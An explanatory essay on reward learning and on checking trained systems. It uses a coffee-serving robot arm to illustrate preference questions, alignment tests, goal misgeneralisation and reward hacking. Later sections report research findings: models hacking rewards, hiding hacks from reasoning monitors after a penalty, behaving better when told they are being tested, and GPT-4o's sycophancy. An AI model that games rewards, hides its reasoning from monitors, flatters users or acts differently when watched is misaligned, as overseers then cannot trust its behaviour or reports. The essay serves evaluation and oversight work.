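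P(B if the laptop matters) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7)) = 0.85

P(B if it does not) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.575)) = 0.36

If the person picks B, the robot multiplies each possibility's previous probability by the matching figure and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

P(laptop matters, given B) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.70

One choice of B therefore raises the probability that the laptop matters from 50 to 70 per cent, and three independent choices of B raise it to 93 per cent. A single choice of A would lower it from 50 to 19 per cent. The 93 per cent figure requires the choices to be independent, because asking the same waiter the same question three times would mostly measure the waiter's consistency.

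Going round the laptop is better on average once the probability that it matters exceeds about 25 per cent, because going round gains 0.17 if the laptop matters and loses 0.0575 if it does not. Replacing the confident zero with even odds that the laptop matters would therefore be enough to keep coffee off the keyboard.

The calculation assumes that people look at the laptop when they answer. Someone who holds the intended weights but overlooks the laptop would compare only the other three features, and would pick path A about 60 per cent of the time. A robot that assumed the person had considered the laptop would drop to 19 per cent and go back to crossing the keyboard. An explanation beside the question can prevent this by showing people what to look at.

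### Better questions and better-informed answers

A second study by Merker and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested such explanations together with a better starting point for the robot's questions. A robot usually starts from what it learned from the demonstrations, including its mistakes. The coffee robot would start out fairly confident that the laptop does not matter and would need its first few questions to overcome that belief.

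Merker and colleagues instead give the robot what they call an informed prior, a set of beliefs it holds before asking any questions. The robot keeps its beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Since most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop, the robot tends to choose pairs of paths that differ in their distance from the laptop.

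In simulation, the informed prior improved the reward by 13.0 per cent over the usual method after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. It did less well when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, because the robot then discarded something it had learned correctly.

In the user study, 12 participants watched pairs of simulated paths and picked the one they preferred. Each person tried all four combinations of an informed or ordinary prior, with or without an explanation. In each combination, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. When there was an explanation, participants were told the neglected feature and asked to focus on it.

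The informed prior and the explanations each improved the reward significantly, by about the same amount. Together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because the robot was asking about the laptop and people were looking at it. Explanations also reduced workload, from about 25 out of 100 to about 17, and made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They did not significantly improve people's sense that the questions covered what the robot needed to learn. Participants tended to rank the two combinations with explanations higher, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.231).

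As in the May study, the researchers told participants the four goals, and the explanation always named the right feature. The starting demonstrations came from a simulated teacher and were the same for everyone. The study therefore shows that people can help a robot whose diagnosis is correct, but it does not test the whole process from a person's careless demonstration to a corrected reward.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering these questions with the workload of demonstrating in the May study. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons (3.8) than for demonstrations (31.7). Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the 6.8-point difference was not significant, and it shrank to 2.6 points when they left out physical demand. There is therefore no clear evidence that comparisons required less thought. Different people took part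 in the two studies, so the workload scores can only be compared roughly.

The robot learns from a question only if the two paths differ in a useful way. If there is no room for the robot to go round the laptop, no pair of paths at that table will show whether people want it to. *CRED* solves this by also changing the scene in simulation, for example by moving objects on the table. In a study with 25 people, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards after six questions was 0.97 on a tabletop task and 0.78 on a delivery route. The researchers specified what participants should prefer, so these figures measure how well the questions recovered a known preference.

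### When the focus is too narrow

Directing all of a person's attention to one feature can create a new error. In the October study's simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved the reward quickly at first, but it then got worse as answers accumulated. The answers showed that the neglected feature mattered, but not how much of the other features people would give up for it. The neglected feature's weight kept growing, and the other weights shrank because the method limits the overall size of the weights.

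The coffee robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose people answer many questions about the laptop alone, and its weight rises to 0.80. The other three weights then total 0.20, which leaves 0.11 for an upright cup if they keep their learned proportions. If one path scores 0.1 higher than another for distance from the laptop but 0.3 lower for an upright cup, it is worse by 0.09 under the intended weights but better by 0.047 under the new ones. The robot would therefore tilt the coffee to gain a little distance from the laptop.

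Some participants noticed the tension. One was not sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features without being told which to focus on. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature, but they have not tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. The coffee robot could first ask a few questions about the laptop, then ask people to consider everything in questions that trade off the laptop against keeping the cup upright.

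How a robot measures a feature can also limit what a correction achieves. Merker and colleagues ran some of their learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. With the ordinary prior, the arm still passed too close to a cat (a box in the simulation) after ten questions, while the informed prior kept it away. Behaviour near the stove improved less visibly than the scores did, because the robot measured distance from the centre of the cooktop and could pass close to its edge without losing much reward. More answers about the stove would not have corrected this measurement.

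### Checking a correction with a few questions

After a correction, the team needs to know whether the new reward is good enough, which is easier than finding out exactly what people want. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this check to a driving test. They call a robot aligned if its behaviour is within an agreed margin of the best possible under the person's reward. In one version of the test, the robot chooses between two trajectories, and the person's reward determines the right answer.

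Each right answer places a limit on the robot's weights. For the coffee robot, preferring path B to path A requires that

0.70 × laptop weight > 0.05 × upright weight + 0.05 × person weight + 0.10 × table weight

The learned weights fail this test, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.0575. But a reward that puts almost all its weight on the laptop would pass, so the team needs a second test. It can use the pair in which one path gains 0.1 in distance from the laptop and loses 0.3 in uprightness. To pass, a reward must rank the more upright path higher, which requires the laptop's weight to be less than three times the cup's. The over-corrected reward, with weights of 0.80 for the laptop and 0.11 for the cup, fails the second test. The designer's hand-edited weights pass both.

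These two questions catch two particular mistakes but do not prove that the robot is aligned. For a proof, Brown and colleagues start with every limit that separates a best action from a worse one, then remove those that follow from the others. Sometimes very few remain. In a small grid world where a robot must reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two comparisons are enough. They check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to continuing to wander on land, and walking on land to walking in water.

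They also prove that two tests can be enough for an unlimited number of environments that share the same situations and reward, if the tester can construct any environment and observe everything the robot would do in it. Learning the robot's reward precisely would take more tests, and more still as the number of situations or the required precision grows. A short test takes less effort because it only has to separate acceptable rewards from unacceptable ones, so the team may not learn from it how to repair a reward that fails.

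The guarantee for tests based on comparisons depends on strong assumptions. The tester must know the right reward, the reward must be a weighted sum of features that the tester and the robot share, and the robot must act optimally for its own reward. If the tester can only observe the robot's actions, an exact guarantee is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

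People rarely know their own reward as a formula, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's choices. They used a driving simulation, first with a simulated person. The best tests correctly classified every reward as aligned or not, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered. In a first pilot with real people's choices, the resulting test was 72 per cent accurate. A café that relied on such a test should expect it to pass some bad rewards or fail some good ones. The team should also test the reward on different comparisons from those used to correct it, because a reward fitted to a set of answers will tend to agree with them.

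If the robot's answers come from its reward function, even a perfect test of this kind checks only the reward, which the arm's policy may not follow.

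## Checking the trained system as well as its reward

Suppose the team has corrected the coffee robot's reward. The laptop's weight is now 0.30, the waiter and the laptop's owner both understand the table of weights, and the reward passes the alignment test. The arm could still carry coffee over a keyboard if the policy didn't learn what training was meant to favour, and reading the reward won't show people whether it did.

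The policy may have learned a different goal that earned just as much reward during training (goal misgeneralisation). It may have found a way to score highly that nobody foresaw (a form of reward hacking). Or the training run may have combined or applied rewards differently from the version that people inspected.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that a reward's closeness to the right one is a poor guide to how well a policy will learn from it. Its benchmark, BIRD, dates from October 2026 and compares systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes reward code. Each simulated task has a reference reward that the language model never sees. The researchers measured the distance between the generated rewards and the reference, using a method that ignores potential shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same best policies. On ten robot-arm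 tasks, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Yet distance hardly predicted how well the trained policies did. Its correlation with their ranking was −0.08 on these tasks and 0.08 on a second set. This does not mean that any reward will do, because most of the generated rewards were much better than random.

### When the policy learns a different goal

Suppose the laptop was on the left of the table in every training scene. A policy that steers round laptops and a policy that always swings right would both take path B and earn 0.83, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. If someone in the café then puts a laptop on the right, the policy that always swings right carries the coffee over it, on a mirror image of path A, and earns 0.66. The reward function correctly scores this path 0.17 lower than going round the laptop, but the score no longer affects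 the policy because training is over.

More varied training scenes would have helped. If the laptop had stood on the right in a fraction p of them, always swinging right would have reduced the average reward by 0.17 × p. If p were 5 per cent, the loss would be less than 0.01, which training could easily fail to correct. If p were 50 per cent, the loss would be 0.085, larger than the reward advantage that led the original robot to move over the keyboard.

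The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. Anyone who had read the reward function would have expected the agent to go for the coin.

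A system can earn the same reward while pursuing any of many goals, just as many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. In CoinRun, unlike in the brake-light example, the reward was right, so reading it would not have revealed the fault.

The agent's skill makes this kind of failure easy to miss. When an undertrained arm spills coffee, the team knows that it needs more training. An arm that has learned to swing right keeps the cup level, so the failure may not show up in any test until somebody moves the laptop. Michaud and colleagues want people to interpret policies as well as rewards, to catch failures that imperfect training introduces. CoinRun adds another reason, since a policy can behave correctly in the scenes it was trained on and still have the wrong goal.

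The team can use the reward's features to help design a test. For each feature, the team asks what else was always present in training when that feature mattered. For example, the laptop may always have been on the left, open and silver. The team can then change each of these one at a time while keeping everything else the same.

### When the policy finds an unforeseen way to score

A policy can also follow its reward exactly and do something nobody wants. The coffee robot's four features are averages along the path, and none of them measures when the coffee arrives. Suppose the table has an empty corner where an upright cup scores 1 on every feature. If the arm waits there for nine-tenths of the trip and then takes path B, it earns

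0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.983

which is well above the 0.83 for delivering the coffee straight away. All four weights match what people want, and the coffee arrives cold. The waiter would probably not notice this by reading the weights, because people who read them imagine a robot that is trying to deliver coffee. Training compares everything the arm could do.

The BIRD researchers found real examples when they checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them rated 257 clips of simulated robots without knowing which method had produced each one. They used five-point scales for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected).

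Sixty-seven clips showed policies controlling humanoid robots whose task was to walk or crawl. Nine of these policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but their robots flailed frantically, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether training caused this, the BIRD researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the reward. It multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort, which all sound like parts of good walking, but a robot can earn all three without walking.

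The raters also gave these clips an average of 0.10 for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they thought that most of the robots had failed at the task as well as looking odd. This matters because a robot need not move like a person. In general, the two raters agreed less on naturalness than on completion, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.83, but 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoids were the lowest possible. Both raters worked on the project and knew the purpose of the study, which would matter more if the judgement were a close one.

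### What a video cannot show

In another BIRD task, a robot arm scratches a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

A person watching the clip could easily miss this, because force does not show on video. The table compares the raters' completion marks with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

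| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Robot assisting a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have opposite causes. In the humanoid tasks, people gave lower marks than the benchmark because they could see that the robots were not really walking, which revealed a fault in the reward. In the patient tasks, people gave higher marks than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose. The camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, so people missed faults that a contact sensor would have recorded.

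Inspecting behaviour therefore does not replace inspecting the reward, though a quick look at the reward might not have been enough either. The reference reward for these patient tasks already has terms for contact force, which would have reassured someone who only checked that force was on the list. It is more useful to check how much a violent press lowers the total reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so if the penalty for one step were no larger than the reward for a good step, a single violent moment would lower the total by about 0.1 per cent. The team could measure this by scoring a gentle trajectory, adding one hard press and scoring it again. It should also log the force during tests.

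Using a vision-language model as the judge does not solve the problem. On high-scoring policies, the average gap between the judge's scores and the benchmark's was about 0.42, nearly double the gap on weaker policies. The gap for human raters stayed near 0.23 throughout. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until the BIRD researchers looked at the clips themselves and made new ones.

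With language models, some of the best evidence is in the reasoning that many of them write before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to read this reasoning during coding tasks and look for reward hacking, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. They found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone, even when the second model is weaker.

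A model that learns to hack its reward can also misbehave in other situations. In the experiments reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models consistently learned to hack their rewards. They then behaved very badly in some tests of other misconduct, but not in all. A team that finds a hack should therefore test the model on other tasks too.

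Tests of behaviour are also less informative if the model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 per cent). The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a good reason to run tests both with and without such cues.

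### When training uses a different reward from the one people read

A team can explain one reward correctly and then train the system on another. Suppose the café adds a button that customers press if they are happy, and each press adds k points to the robot's reward. Most customers have no laptop and like fast coffee, so they press it after 90 per cent of deliveries by path A and 50 per cent by path B. Path B is still 0.17 ahead on the four features, but path A gains an average of 0.4 × k more from the button. Once k is above 0.425, the robot does best by going over the keyboard again. The table of weights still correctly shows 0.30 for the laptop, but it leaves out the button.

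Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Because the update combined several changes, the new signal may not be the whole explanation.

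In the review before launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and decided to launch the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after the launch and later said the decision was wrong.

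OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model that has learned to earn approval tends to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was a weak check on this fault, however many people took part.

Explaining each signal separately would not have been enough either. A designer might have learned that the primary signal discouraged flattery and that the ratings sometimes encouraged it, without knowing which effect would be stronger. To find out, the designer could have scored pairs of replies, one honest and one flattering, with all the signals combined and weighted as in training. The review steps that OpenAI lists all examine the finished model, whereas scoring such pairs could have given a warning before training began. The model might still have learned kinds of flattery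 that the pairs did not include.

Developers can also apply a reward to the wrong part of a model's output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start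 there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and its score doesn't drop if it leaves them out. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, though two runs are limited evidence.

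Anyone who read "penalty for taking shortcuts" in a description of this reward would probably have approved of it. The description was accurate but didn't say which text the penalty applied to. A reward explanation should therefore list each term's input as well as its weight. This mistake is especially serious because it also weakens the monitoring that Baker and colleagues found so useful. Other parts of training can weaken monitoring too. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, adding a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model led to models that hacked while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

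### How reading the reward narrows the search

Although a system can go wrong in all these ways despite a well-understood reward, understanding the reward is still useful. Tests of the system's behaviour can miss problems too, and a bad run is hard to diagnose without the reward. To find the cause, the team can score the bad run and a good alternative with both the reward that people inspected and the reward that training used. The table shows these scores for the coffee robot, with path B as the good alternative and a button worth 0.5 points.

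| What the arm does | Inspected reward (bad run, path B) | Training reward (bad run, path B) | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a laptop on the right | 0.66, 0.83 | 0.66, 0.83 | The policy learned a different goal |
| Waits in the corner | 0.983, 0.83 | 0.983, 0.83 | The reward ignores delivery time |
| Crosses a keyboard after the café adds the button | 0.66, 0.83 | 1.11, 1.08 | People inspected a different reward |

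Someone who only watched the arm would see the same mistake in the first and last rows, but the remedies differ. More varied training scenes would help in the first case, and a smaller bonus for the button would help in the last.

A policy that only needs more training would produce the same pattern as the first row, so the team should also run the arm in the original training scenes. If the arm does well there, the policy has probably learned the wrong goal. The scores also depend on the robot's measurements, so a bad path may score well if the camera missed the laptop. The comparison requires a record of the reward used in training, which outsiders rarely have.

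Reading a reward could also make a team overconfident. Designers who have found and fixed the zero may think the job is done and test the arm less thoroughly. They can guard against this by choosing the tests before they read the reward, then adding more based on what they find.

### A checklist for each release

A team could run these checks before each release and repeat them whenever it changes the reward, the training scenes or the model.

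| Possible fault | Test for the coffee robot | Test for a language model | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy learned a different goal | Move the laptop to places where it never stood in training | Remove or reverse cues that always went with good answers in training | Skilful behaviour that the inspected reward scores poorly |
| The policy found an unforeseen way to score | Watch the highest-scoring runs and log force, tilt and delivery time | Read the reasoning and output of the highest-scoring runs, with and without any mention of a test | A bad run that outscores a good one |
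| Training used a different reward | Score the same paths with the inspected reward and with the code that training runs | Score honest and flattering replies with all signals combined, and check which text each signal receives | The two rewards rank a pair differently |
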